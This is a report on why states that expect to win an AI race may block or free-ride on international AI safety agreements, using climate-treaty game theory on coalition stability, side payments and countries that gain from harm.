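# Why states that expect to gain from advanced AI may block safety agreements

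## The problem of the reluctant winner

A safety agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) limits how states develop or use advanced AI, to reduce a risk they share. The risk may be that people lose control of very capable systems, that someone uses AI to engineer a pandemic, or that military AI upsets the deterrence between great powers. A simple version, which Finke (2026) analyzes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, would cap the computing power a developer may use to train a model. At their Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China, the two states with the most capable AI, agreed only to a dialogue and a communications channel for serious incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

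Secrecy, mistrust and the difficulty of inspecting data centres are among the obstacles to an agreement with real limits. Another is that some states may expect to do better without limits, and this would remain an obstacle even if inspectors could see everything. An expected winner is a state that believes unrestrained AI development would serve it better than a given agreement would. One example is a government that counts on its own companies to build the most powerful systems and would rather see them race than accept a cap. The belief may be wrong. It also concerns one particular agreement, so a state that refuses one text may sign another.

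Being ahead is different from expecting to win. The leader is the state with the most advanced AI, and the follower is the state closest behind it. Finke takes the United States as the leader, with models around seven months ahead of China's. A leader may badly want a cap if it fears losing control of its own systems, while a follower may want no cap if it thinks it is about to overtake the leader. Observers can measure at least roughly who is ahead, but it is much harder to find out which governments expect to win.

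### No state joins against its will

Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A treaty obtained by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter is void. A state that has joined an agreement is a signatory, and one that has not is an outsider. (Lawyers would say "party", since a signature alone does not always bind a state, but economists use "signatory" for both.) In Finke's scenario, the NATO members and China are signatories, and some states with much smaller AI capabilities remain outsiders.

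In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the economist William Nordhaus describes a "Westphalian dilemma", named after the 1648 peace that recognised a system of sovereign states. A government can tax and command within its borders, but no majority of governments can make a reluctant one help pay for something that benefits them all. He adds that agreement is hardest to reach where costs and benefits fall very unequally, as they do with AI. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, describes a stark disparity between the nations that develop frontier AI and those that mainly use it, and warns that this leaves cooperation on safety to a few decision-makers. If one of the few countries with a frontier developer refused to sign an agreement, a hundred signatures from countries without one would limit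 very little.

An agreement therefore has to give every state it needs at least as much as that state expects from refusing. Economists call this condition the participation constraint. If a government values the race at 100 and the agreement at 90, it stays out until somebody closes the gap of 10. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) uses a related condition, individual rationality, which compares a country's payoff with what it could get by acting alone. The choice of comparison matters because, after one state refuses, the others may go ahead without it or the whole agreement may collapse, and the refuser may value those two outcomes very differently.

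Negotiators can close the gap with a side payment, meaning money, technology, access or another benefit given to a state for joining. Among other ideas, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a joint research initiative that would pool the signatories' resources and talent. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a state lagging in AI could offer concessions to a leader that has no interest in an equal agreement.

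Another tool is issue linkage, which makes cooperation on one issue depend on cooperation on another. Nordhaus proposes that members of a climate agreement put a tariff on all imports from non-members. For AI, an equivalent would be a rule that only signatories may buy the most advanced chips. In the example above, a side payment raises the 90, while a tariff on outsiders lowers the 100.

States also have to stay in an agreement after they consent to it. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol on climate and the United States left the Paris Agreement, as Grabisch and colleagues note. Economists therefore ask whether a group of signatories would hold together, using two tests from a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels. An agreement has internal stability if no signatory would do better by leaving while the others stay, and external stability if no outsider would do better by joining. An agreement could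 pass both tests and still change nothing, for example if its signatories had no frontier models to limit.

### Three ways of expecting to gain

The most familiar hope is to build the most powerful systems first and gain a strategic advantage, though the size of that advantage is disputed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) represents it as ranging from nothing to winner-takes-all. President Trump talks as if it were close to winner-takes-all. He has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on the technology "wins", according to *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026). A cap on training would restrict the systems that a state with this hope wants to build.

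A state may instead expect to earn the most from selling AI, whether or not it is the first to develop new capabilities. ABC News contrasts American companies, which are pursuing the most advanced AI with the best chips and a growing number of data centres, with a Chinese effort to spread cheaper open-source models around the world. A seller worries about market share and whether foreign customers will still be allowed to buy its products. A cap on the largest training runs might not hurt it, and might even help by stopping a rival from pulling further ahead, but a ban on releasing open models would hurt it a great deal.

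A government may also expect to gain from AI even if it expects AI to harm its own country. It may think AI will disrupt every economy, through unemployment or cyberattacks, but expect its rivals to suffer more. This is a relative gain, which is measured against a rival's position, so one side's gain is the other's loss. If the disruption cut one state's output by 5% and its rival's by 15%, the first state would be poorer, but a government concerned with its standing would see a win. The same reasoning can spoil an agreement that makes both sides richer, because the side that gains less will regard it as a defeat. Trump's warning that efforts to regulate AI would help China follows this reasoning, since it judges regulation by its effect on a rival.

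One government may hold all of these expectations at once, but they call for different offers. Other states could in principle compensate it for lost export earnings with money, but it is much less clear what anyone could offer for a lost chance at military supremacy.

### Free riding and blocking

States stay out of agreements for different reasons, which can look alike. Free riding means staying outside an agreement while benefiting from others' restraint. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how countries benefit when other nations restrict dangerous AI capabilities, but prefer to keep their own advantages in development. A middle power is a free rider if it continues a loosely supervised programme while a cap among the great powers makes catastrophe less likely for everybody. Blomquist and colleagues point out that each actor can benefit from others' safety investments without bearing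 the cost, so each may invest too little. A free rider still wants the agreement to exist and hopes that the others will sign it.

Blocking means preventing an agreement or stripping it of its content, whether by veto, dilution, pressure on other states, or a refusal that makes the agreement pointless. For example, a state that sells AI services worldwide is blocking if it presses the countries that buy them to remove the binding limits from a draft agreement. It has reason to oppose other states signing, because each importer that signs may become a smaller market. Unlike a free rider, it would prefer that no state made the effort to limit AI.

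How negotiators treat a refusal affects free riders and blockers differently. If they announce that the agreement will lapse unless a certain state signs, a free rider may well give in, since it would rather contribute than see the agreement fail, but a blocker gains a veto. If they announce that they will go ahead regardless, the free rider gets what it wanted, while the blocker has to worry.

In a race between two states, the leader is harder to classify. It would welcome a cap on the follower alone, as any free rider would. But the follower has little reason to accept a cap unless the leader does too, so the choice is between a joint cap and no cap, and a leader that expects to win prefers no cap. Its refusal counts as blocking because it makes the agreement pointless, even if the leader never lobbies anyone.

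Climate scholars disagree about which motive explains more. Aklin and Mildenberger (*Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, 2020) reviewed quantitative data, archives and elite interviews, and found the evidence for the free-riding account weak relative to its enormous influence. They argue that climate politics is better described as distributive conflict, a struggle over who gains and loses from a policy. Kennard and Schnakenberg (*Comment*, 2023) responded to the two predictions that this critique attributes to the free-riding account: that countries reciprocate one another's policies, and that they do little without a formal agreement to restrain free riders. Whoever is right about climate, the exchange is a good reason not to assume that every state avoiding an AI agreement is free riding.

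### What a state compares

Each government compares how well it expects to do with the agreement and without it. The comparison depends on its share of the gains, its chance of winning, the risk of a catastrophe that strikes everyone, and how much it trusts the others to comply.

The share of the gains is how much of AI's benefits the state would keep under the agreement, compared with what the winner and the loser of a race would each get. An agreement that preserves a leader's advantage offers the leader more than one that erases it. A higher perceived chance of winning pushes a state towards refusal. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on how they perceive the situation, whatever the reality. If two rivals each put their own chance of winning at 70%, they cannot both be right, yet both may refuse an agreement that would have suited them both at the true odds.

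A state that expects to win the AI race may still have reason to join a safety agreement, because an AI system that escapes control threatens its developer as much as the developer's rival. Aarne and Petrie argue that even a state with an 80% chance of winning may do better by joining, on plausible assumptions about how much it values winning and how dangerous it thinks an uncontrolled race would be. Their conclusion depends on those assumptions, and governments differ over both.

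An agreement is worth less to a state that doesn't trust the others to comply. *The AI Risk Spectrum* raises the possibility that a country signs and then continues development in secret, through classified programmes or private companies. A state that complies while its rival cheats could end up worse off than if it had never signed. A cheat's gain depends largely on how quickly the others find out. Finke considers a pessimistic case in which signatories have no technical means of halting one another's development, so the main reason to comply is the damage that a violation would do to a state's reputation. This gives little protection to a state that thinks the first to cheat could win outright.

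Similar considerations appeared earlier in work on companies. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists five factors that help AI developers cooperate: high trust, large shared gains, little to lose from cooperating when others don't, little to gain from not cooperating when others do, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates. These factors transfer fairly easily to states, but states, unlike companies, have no government above them that can turn a promise into law.

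### Why climate research comes first

Economists have studied this comparison in climate treaties for about three decades. Climate suits it because emissions cross borders, no authority can compel a country to cut them, and the country that cuts pays the cost while every country shares the benefit. Countries also differ in how much they stand to lose, and Grabisch and colleagues use an illustration with countries that are "vulnerable" and "invulnerable" to pollution. Researchers have studied side payments, issue linkage, punishments and minimum numbers of ratifications, largely because their basic models predict that very few countries will join without these measures.

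The resemblance is limited because no country gains a decisive military advantage by emitting more carbon dioxide. A model that leaves out rivalry may therefore misjudge what it takes to bring a leading state into an agreement. Models built specifically for AI include rivalry, but the conclusions of any model depend on what its author assumes states want. Testing those assumptions requires other evidence: laboratory experiments in which players with unequal stakes try to cooperate, past treaties that had to win over states with something to lose, signs of who expects to gain from AI and how firmly they believe it, and what governments have accepted or refused in AI diplomacy since 2023.

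## How climate-treaty models predict who joins

In the standard economic model of a climate treaty, every country gains when any other country cuts its emissions, and all would be better off if they all made deep cuts. Yet the simplest versions predict that a treaty will keep only two or three members. Free riding can therefore explain a great deal of refusal even when no country expects to be better off without a treaty.

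### The two-stage model

Countries first decide simultaneously whether to join. The signatories, which economists call a coalition, then jointly choose how much each will restrain its emissions to maximize their combined payoff. Each outsider chooses the level that maximizes its own payoff. Every country can foresee how much restraint a given membership would produce, so it decides whether to join by comparing its payoffs inside and outside the coalition.

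Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, sets out the assumptions behind the standard climate-treaty model. There is only one agreement, any country may join it, and countries decide once. Each country acts as a single decision-maker, with no conflict between ministries or lobbies. Signatories do what they promised, so leaving means withdrawing openly. Economists study secret cheating with different models.

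Claude d'Aspremont and three co-authors devised the tests of internal and external stability in 1983 for cartels. Cartel members hold back output to keep the price high, while a firm outside the cartel can sell as much as it likes at that price. According to Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, two papers from the early 1990s extended the tests to environmental treaties.

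*Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) required a coalition to be profitable as well as stable, meaning that its members also had to do better than they would with no agreement. Coalitions that met both conditions existed but tended to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) used both the two-stage model and a model in which countries meet repeatedly. In both, treaties could do little when many countries shared the resource.

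### Why a fourth signatory would leave

Barrett works through a simple case in *The economics of international agreements* (1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Suppose there are N identical countries. Let q be one country's restraint, such as the tonnes of carbon dioxide it chooses not to emit, and let Q be the total restraint of all N countries. Each country's payoff is

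bQ − cq²/2

The number b is what a country gains from one unit of restraint anywhere in the world. The other term is what the country loses through its own restraint. Because of the square, each further unit adds a larger loss than the last.

A country's qth unit of restraint costs it cq and brings it a benefit of b. A country outside the treaty stops at b/c units, where the cost of another unit equals its benefit. Signatories also count one another's gains. With s signatories, each unit is worth sb to the group, so each signatory supplies sb/c units. In a treaty of four, each signatory does four times as much as an outsider.

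Now suppose that one of the s signatories leaves. Its own restraint drops from sb/c to b/c, which saves it (s² − 1)b²/2c. But total restraint falls by 2(s − 1)b/c. Half of that fall is the leaver's own, and the other half comes from the remaining signatories, who each ease off a little because they have one country fewer to care about. The fall costs the leaver 2(s − 1)b²/c. It will stay only if this loss is at least as large as the saving:

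2(s − 1) ≥ (s² − 1)/2

This rearranges to (s − 1)(s − 3) ≤ 0, so at most three signatories stay. This limit doesn't depend on b, c or the number of countries. When a pollutant is more harmful, a country loses more by leaving the treaty, but signatories also promise larger cuts, so what the country gains by leaving rises in the same proportion.

The test for outsiders gives a similar answer. If a treaty has two members, an outsider does equally well by joining or staying out. Barrett assumes that it joins, so the model predicts a treaty with three members.

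The table shows the payoffs for ten countries when b and c both equal 1.

| Signatories | Total restraint | Payoff to a signatory | Payoff to an outsider | Payoff to a signatory that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| 8 | 66 | 34 | 65.5 | 51.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

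A signatory in a treaty of four gets 14 and would get 15.5 by leaving, because it would save 7.5 in costs and lose only 6 in benefits. A treaty of all ten is profitable in Carraro and Siniscalco's sense, since each member gets 50, more than five times what it would get with no treaty. But it isn't stable, because a member would get 81.5 by leaving, a far larger gain than in the treaty of four.

The stable treaty of three raises total restraint from 10 to 16, out of a possible 100, and captures about 12% of what the ten countries could gain together by cooperating fully. With a hundred countries, the treaty would still have three members and would capture about 0.1% of the possible gain, but it would capture 45% with five countries and all of it with three. The FAO report also concludes that an effective agreement can hold when only a few countries are involved. This is fairly encouraging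 for AI, where only a handful of states have frontier developers, provided that their payoffs are at all similar to these.

Even a treaty of three may be hard to reach. Each signatory gets 11.5 and each outsider 15.5, so all ten countries would rather be among the seven that stay out. Barrett admits that it isn't obvious how three would come forward. Finus points out that it is also stable for nobody to join, since a country that signs alone changes nothing.

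### Larger treaties that achieve little

The limit of three countries depends on this payoff formula. If each unit of restraint costs the same however much a country has already done, no treaty holds, according to the FAO report. If each added unit of restraint brings less benefit as the total grows, a stable treaty can include any number of countries, from none to all of them. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that even three countries are too many to sustain cooperation on some problems, while 200 can sustain it on others.

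Large treaties tend to hold when there is little to gain from them. Countries may already be doing most of what a treaty would require, or restraint may be so expensive that even full cooperation would require very little. Either way, a member saves little by leaving, so it may as well stay. The FAO report gives the example of rich countries that pay to conserve biodiversity. With one set of numbers, up to 71 of them could sustain full cooperation, but for a group of 20, full cooperation was worth only 0.02 more in total than acting separately. With another set, that gain was 1,823, but no more than three countries could sustain full cooperation. Having many signatories is therefore weak evidence that a treaty achieves much.

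The order in which countries act also matters in some models. When the damage from pollution gets steeper as emissions build up, a cut by one country makes further emissions less harmful, and outsiders respond by emitting more. Signatories that commit before the outsiders choose can take this response into account. *Stable IEAs when countries choose emission and abatement separately* (Diamantoudi and colleagues, 2022) reports that, with payoffs of this kind, earlier work found at most two signatories if all countries choose at once and at most four if the signatories move first. (IEA stands for international environmental agreement.) The paper describes the larger treaties as bringing little improvement in welfare, a result known as the "paradox of cooperation". In the bQ model the order makes no difference, because an outsider chooses the same amount, b/c, whatever the others do.

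The set-up also applies to problems other than carbon emissions. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations* (Singer and Musacchio, 2010) uses a version with transfers to study the removal of old satellites from orbit.

### Countries that differ

Real countries are not identical, and one might hope that the keenest would carry a treaty. To see whether they would, give each country i its own benefit bᵢ and its own cost cᵢ. Both are positive, so every country still gains from restraint. (Countries that restraint actually harms need a different model.) A signatory now chooses its restraint by adding up the benefits of all the signatories and dividing by its own cost. Repeating the calculation for a country that considers leaving gives a compact condition. Country i stays only if

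2 × Σ(cᵢ/cⱼ) ≥ (Σ(bⱼ/bᵢ))²

where both sums run over its partners j in the treaty. For identical countries this becomes 2(s − 1) ≥ (s − 1)², which again allows three.

The right-hand side is large for a country that gains much less from restraint than its partners do. Such a country tends to leave, because the treaty requires it to restrain itself mainly for their benefit. If two countries have equal costs and one gains more than about 1.4 times as much as the other, even a treaty between only the two breaks down. The left-hand side is large for a country whose restraint is unusually expensive. The treaty requires little restraint from that country, so it has little reason to leave.

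If countries differ only in their benefits or only in their costs, a stable treaty still has at most three members. A treaty of four would lose the member with the least to gain or the one with the lowest cost of cutting emissions. A larger treaty can be stable only if countries differ in both. *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements* (Pavlova and de Zeeuw, 2012) studies this case and finds that large coalitions can be stable even without transfers. But these coalitions have to include countries that benefit a lot from emitting and suffer little from pollution, and such countries contribute hardly anything.

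Suppose that two big countries have b = 20 and c = 1, while the other eight have b = 1 and c = 550. All ten will sign, and none will want to leave. Total restraint is then about 96.7, of which the eight small countries provide 0.7. A treaty between only the two big countries would produce about 80. Almost all of the difference comes from the big countries, which do more once they count the small countries' interests. A treaty of two raises the combined payoff by 720 compared with no treaty, and adding the other eight raises it by only another 80. Pavlova and de Zeeuw conclude that, without transfers, a small coalition of countries that matter is better than a large coalition of unimportant ones.

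The eight sign because this treaty divides emissions cuts by cost and leaves them almost none to make. They would have much less reason to sign a treaty that required equal restraint from everyone, as a cap on the size of AI training runs might.

Diamantoudi and colleagues reach a bleaker result in a model where each additional unit of emissions does more damage than the last. They divide countries into two types, one more sensitive to pollution than the other, and prove that a stable treaty has at most two members. A treaty with one country of each type is stable only if the types are almost identical. If the types differ more, both members must be of the same type, and if they differ greatly, only two of the more sensitive countries can form a stable treaty.

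In one of the paper's examples, ten countries of the less sensitive type can sustain a treaty of two, but if five of them are instead more than twice as sensitive, no treaty can be sustained. The paper presents this as a sign that differences between countries can make free riding worse. However, ten countries that were all of the more sensitive type would also fail the paper's condition for a treaty of two, so some of the effect comes from greater sensitivity itself, which raises what a treaty requires of its members. Emissions are also lower without the treaty, at 60 compared with 66.7, because the more sensitive countries cut back on their own.

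The two papers disagree about whether large treaties are possible, and Diamantoudi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the shape of the damage function. They disagree much less about how much a treaty achieves without transfers. Differences among countries that all want restraint don't by themselves produce a treaty that is both large and demanding.

### What the others do after a country leaves

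All these results assume that a country considering leaving a treaty expects the other signatories to stay and ease their restraint only a little. Grabisch and colleagues attribute the small size of stable treaties entirely to the stability tests, which include this assumption. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, divided the field into a pessimistic thesis of "Small Stable Coalitions" and an optimistic thesis of a "Grand Stable Coalition". Much of the disagreement is about how a country should expect the other signatories to respond if it leaves.

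Before leaving a treaty, a farsighted country, as Finus describes it, considers who would leave next and where the departures would stop. Consider a treaty of five among the ten identical countries in the table. If one member leaves and the others stay, it gets 21.5 instead of 17.5, so under the standard test it leaves. But the remaining treaty of four isn't stable either. Another member leaves, the treaty settles at three, and the first country to leave ends up with 15.5. A farsighted country would stay, because it would foresee that leaving gets it 15.5 rather than 21.5, which is less than the 17.5 it gets as a member.

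A treaty of eight holds for the same reason. If one member left, two more would follow, and the first to leave would get 29.5 outside a treaty of five instead of the 34 it gets as a member. A treaty of all ten countries still fails, because if one left, only one more would follow, and the first to leave would get 65.5 outside a treaty of eight instead of 50. Even so, a treaty of eight produces 66 units of restraint, about four times the 16 that a treaty of three produces. The increase comes from changing what countries expect of one another, since the costs and benefits are the same as before.

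Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, used cooperative game theory, in which an agreement is in the "core" if no group of countries could do better by leaving. Whether a group would do better depends on how the remaining countries respond. In their version, the gamma-core, the remaining countries stop cooperating and each acts in its own interest, so a single exit ends the treaty. In the table's example, a country that left alone would fall from 50 to 9.5, and even nine countries that left together and kept cooperating would get only 41.5 each, so all ten stay in the treaty. When countries differ, this result also requires suitable transfers.

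Finus objects that this punishment is very strong. He argues that a theory in which the full treaty is always stable can't do much to explain why cooperation on the global environment has gone so badly. Countries also might not carry out the punishment. After one country leaves the treaty of ten, the remaining nine would get 41.5 each by keeping the treaty and 9.5 each by abandoning it, so each would have to give up 32 to punish the leaver. Chander defends the assumption in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, arguing that the remaining countries have reason to break up if they judge each move by its final outcome. Grabisch and colleagues report a compromise from Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, who place farsightedness between the optimistic belief that a treaty survives an exit intact and the fear that it collapses completely.

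The same doubt arises when countries meet repeatedly. Suppose all ten cooperate each year until one cheats, after which every country acts alone forever. A country that cheated would get 90.5 that year and 9.5 in every later year, instead of 50 every year. In the FAO report, Barrett shows that this threat deters cheating if countries value next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's, however many countries there are. But once a country had cheated, all ten would gain by forgiving it and cooperating again. Every country can foresee this, which weakens the threat. Barrett therefore counts only punishments that the other countries would have no reason to call off. Under that requirement, full cooperation again becomes hard to sustain among many countries when the gains are large.

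The threat that a treaty will collapse if one country leaves is more believable when very few countries matter. If only two states can build frontier AI and one of them leaves an agreement to limit it, the other may see no point in holding back alone. But the threat deters countries in these models because each gets a payoff of 50 under full cooperation and only 9.5 without a treaty, whereas a state that expects to win from AI would welcome the collapse.

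## Models in which some countries gain from the harm

In the standard climate models, every country benefits when another restrains itself. But a state that expects to gain from the harm can lose when others restrain themselves. A cold country may hope for better harvests in a warmer climate, and a state that counts on winning an AI race may fear a slowdown everywhere. Barrett's formula can describe such a state if b, the state's gain from each unit of restraint anywhere in the world, is negative.

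### Two worried states and one expected winner

The following example was constructed for this report, not taken from a published model. Three states each have the payoff bQ − q²/2, where q is the state's own restraint, Q is the total restraint of all three, and b is the state's gain from each unit of Q. Two worried states have b = 3, and an expected winner has b = −1. Restraint can't be negative, so the winner can refuse to hold back but can't undo the others' restraint.

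With no treaty, each worried state supplies 3 units and the winner supplies none. Q is 6, and the payoffs are 13.5 for each worried state and −6 for the winner. If the two worried states sign a treaty, each counts the other's benefit as well as its own and supplies 6 units. Q rises to 12, and the payoffs are 18 for each worried state and −12 for the winner.

The treaty leaves the winner 6 worse off, even though the winner hasn't signed it or taken any action. The winner would therefore give up as much as 6 to prevent the treaty, which makes it a blocker rather than a free rider. It would lose by paying the worried states to drop the treaty, because they gain 9 from it together, but it could spend up to 6 on lobbying or threats. If the winner's b were below −1.5, the treaty would leave it more than 9 worse off, and it could gain by paying them to drop the treaty.

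If all three states join and choose the restraint that maximizes their combined payoff, each supplies 5 units, because a unit is worth 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 to the group. Q is then 15, and the payoffs are 32.5 for each worried state and −27.5 for the winner. The winner is 15.5 worse off than if it had stayed out of the treaty of two, so it needs a side payment of at least that much to join. The worried states together gain 29 compared with that treaty, so they can make the payment and still be better off.

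The winner loses 12.5 from its own restraint and 3 from the rise in total restraint. The worried states gain so much partly because the winner's first units of restraint reduce its payoff only slightly, which lets the worried states restrain themselves less while total restraint rises. The deal also holds once made. If the worried states share the minimum payment equally, each ends up with 24.75, and either would get only 16.5 by leaving while the other two states stayed.

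The payment needed to get the winner to sign depends on what the other two countries would do if it refused. If they would go ahead anyway, the payment is 15.5. If they would give up, the winner could get −6 by refusing, rather than the −12 it would get if they went ahead, so the payment rises to 21.5.

### When the winner's signature weakens the treaty

Bringing the winner into a deal doesn't always produce more restraint. The table compares a treaty among all three countries with one between the two worried countries, as the winner's dislike of restraint increases. The two-country treaty always produces 12 units of restraint. The comparison excludes side payments.

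| Winner's b | Total restraint with all three | Change for each worried state | Change for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15 | +14.5 | −15.5 |
| −2 | 12 | +10 | −8 |
| −3 | 9 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| −4 | 6 | −2 | +22 |
| −6 | 0 | −18 | +72 |

Once b falls below −2, bringing the winner into the treaty lowers total restraint below 12. At −3, all three states prefer the larger treaty without any payments between them. The winner accepts 3 units of restraint of its own because total restraint falls by 3, and the worried states save more in costs than they lose in protection. An expected winner that signs willingly and asks for nothing may be doing so because its participation has weakened the treaty.

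At −4, the two worried states would rather keep the winner out, but the standard model lets any country join, and this winner wants to. Neither worried state would leave on its own, because the other two members would then stop restraining themselves altogether. The weaker three-member treaty therefore passes the usual stability tests, even though both worried states would prefer a treaty between just the two of them.

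If the winner's b is −6, its loss from each unit of restraint equals the others' combined benefit, so no restraint is jointly worthwhile. This conclusion assumes that the winner's expectations are correct. If its true b were 3, like the others', full cooperation would produce 27 units, while a treaty designed around its mistaken belief would produce none.

### Countries that gain from warming

Some climate economists have built models in which warming helps certain places. *Climate change around the world* (Krusell and Smith, 2022) divides the globe into about 19,000 regions, each of which is most productive at an average temperature of about 12°C. Warming from 10°C to 12°C raises a region's productivity by about 1%, while warming from 12°C to 14°C lowers it by about 2%. In the model, a uniform carbon tax with no payments between regions raises average welfare, but some regions gain and others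 lose, often by much more than the average benefit.

Estimates of how much the winners gain vary widely. *Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?* (Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues, 2021) projects that unchecked climate change would raise output in 2200 by 2.6% in Canada and 3.9% in Russia, and lower it by 43.9% in India. *Global warming as an asymmetric public bad* (Giraudet and Guivarch, 2017) cites a projection in which warming raises Russian income per person by 419% by 2100. Russia's b would be slightly negative under the first estimate and far below zero under the second. Because economists disagree this much about how warming affects output, a government's estimate of what it would gain from an AI race deserves little confidence.

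If the gains are as small as in the first estimate, a deal looks feasible. Kotlikoff and colleagues find that a carbon tax combined with transfers could raise the welfare of every generation in every region by 4.3%. The largest transfers, around 15% of consumption, go to current and near-term generations in Russia, former Soviet Central Asia and Eastern Europe, because their industries use a lot of fossil fuel, which the tax makes expensive. As in the three-state example, the transfers mainly compensate countries for the cost of their own restraint. Collecting the money may be the hardest part, since Indians born after 2200 would pay about 40% of their lifetime consumption, and Kotlikoff and colleagues acknowledge that later generations might refuse.

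It may also be better to leave some countries out. Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, looks for the combination of member countries, carbon tax and tariff on non-members that would most improve world welfare. The best group excludes Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, among others, and sets a tax of $110 per ton of carbon dioxide. The excluded countries would join only if the tax were very small, because they would lose oil and gas revenue. Gains from warming play no part in the explanation, but the trade-off is the same as in the table, since getting these countries to sign would give up more restraint than their membership would add.

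In other models, countries act to offset one another's choices. *Winners and Losers in a World with Global Warming* (Caplan, Ellis and Silva, 1998) describes two countries that each divide their labour between farming and industry, which emits greenhouse gases. Warming damages one country's farms and improves the other's. If each government considers only its own country, the winner expands industry further than its products alone would justify, because the emissions help its farmers. The loser restricts its industry because the emissions hurt its farmers.

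Two kinds of agreement are then possible. One would lower total emissions, but Caplan and colleagues think it unlikely because the losers would have to pay the winners to cut back. The losers are probably poor countries near the equator, and many of the winners are rich countries in the north. The other kind would leave total emissions unchanged, so it wouldn't reduce the harm. The winner would emit one unit less and the loser one unit more, and both would be better off because each would move its industry closer to the level that its products justify. A winner and a loser can therefore agree to such a trade even if they disagree completely about how much warming there should be.

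Giraudet and Guivarch find that a similar exchange can sometimes reduce warming as well. In their model, warming saves a cold region money on heating and costs a warm region money on air conditioning. Without an agreement, the cold region cuts emissions too little and the warm region cuts too much, since it ignores the cold region's gain from warming. Under full cooperation, the cold region cuts more and the warm region cuts less. If cuts are equally expensive in both regions, and the warm region's loss from warming is between 1 and about 1.4 times the cold region's gain, both benefit from cooperation without any payment. Above that ratio, the warm region has to pay the cold one. If cuts cost the warm region twice as much as the cold one, it has to pay whenever its loss exceeds the cold region's gain.

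The countries that are harmed would make that payment to the countries that benefit. Giraudet and Guivarch point out that this clashes with the UN climate principle that countries should act according to their different responsibilities and capabilities, because warm regions have tended to contribute less to the problem. Even if a deal makes economic sense, voters may see it as paying a polluter to stop.

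### When states can push back

So far the winner in the three-state example could only refuse to help. Suppose it can also undo some of the others' work, so that its restraint can be negative. Outside the treaty, it would then supply −1 unit of restraint, using resources to cancel what the worried states were using resources to provide. Expanding the treaty from two states to three would now raise the combined payoff by 19, compared with 13.5 before, because it would also end this waste.

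*Agreeing on public goods or bads* (Ansink and Weikard, 2025) presents a model of "gobs", the economist Martin Weitzman's term for things that are good for some and bad for others. An earlier version (Ansink and Weikard, 2023) compares this to a room in which some people turn up the heating while others open the windows. Everyone gets the same temperature, and much of the effort is wasted.

In the model, all agents face one common level, G. Agent i prefers the level βᵢ, and it can push G up or down by an amount gᵢ. Its payoff is

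βᵢG − G²/2 − gᵢ²/2

The sum of the first two terms is largest when G equals βᵢ, and the last term is the loss from pushing in either direction. If nobody pushes, G is 0. The agents then play the usual two-stage game.

If one agent prefers a level of −1 and the other prefers 1, each pushes by 1 in its own direction. The pushes cancel, so the level stays at 0, and each agent has a payoff of −½. If they agree to stop, the level is still 0, but both payoffs rise to 0.

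An example with four agents shows how a larger coalition holds together. The agents prefer levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4. With no agreement, the first pushes the level down by 1, the second does nothing, and the other two push it up by 1 and 2. The level ends up at 2, and half the effort cancels out. If all four cooperate, each pushes the level up by 0.59, the level is 2.35, and their combined payoff rises from −2 to 0.76.

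The agent that prefers the lowest level gets −0.09 inside the coalition and would get −1.39 outside, because the other three would push the level up to 2.55 and it would put a great deal of effort into pushing back. Only the second agent needs a payment to stay, and 0.11 is enough. It does fairly well outside because the others' efforts leave the level close to the one it wants. A strong opponent can therefore be easier to keep in a coalition than a moderate one, provided that the others would carry on without it.

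Ansink and Weikard prove that the coalition of all agents is stable unless the agents are nearly identical. Their formula implies that a coalition of all three agents is stable if the standard deviation of their preferred levels is at least about 16% of the average. For ten agents, the threshold is about 8%. If the preferred levels average zero, the coalition of all agents is always stable. They also find that agents hardly ever push in opposite directions once a stable coalition has formed. If an outsider were pushing against the coalition, both sides could usually save enough by joining together that the larger coalition would be stable.

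This is far more hopeful than the usual model, in which outsiders benefit from a coalition and only a few countries join. In this model, a coalition can harm outsiders by moving the level away from the one they want. Countries join to influence the level, to receive payments and to stop wasting effort. When their preferences are almost the same, they all try to move the level in the same direction, and they free ride again.

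The result depends on several assumptions. Coalition members can pay one another, and they arrange the payments so that the coalition holds whenever its combined payoff is large enough. All agents can push in either direction with equal ease, know one another's preferences, and choose only once. Ansink and Weikard warn that a wasteful contest can still be rational in other settings. For instance, two states that each expect to win may see little to save by calling the contest off.

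The model also assumes that an agent spends resources on pushing back only to change the common level, and gets nothing else from it. A state that responds to others' restraint by accelerating its own AI programme also gets products and military capabilities, so ending the contest would save it much less than the model implies.

A stable agreement that includes everyone may still require no restraint. The two agents in the simple case agree to do nothing, and so does any group whose preferred levels of provision average zero. Ansink and Weikard note that the level of provision can't measure success when some members want less of it, but a worried state would care a great deal about that level.

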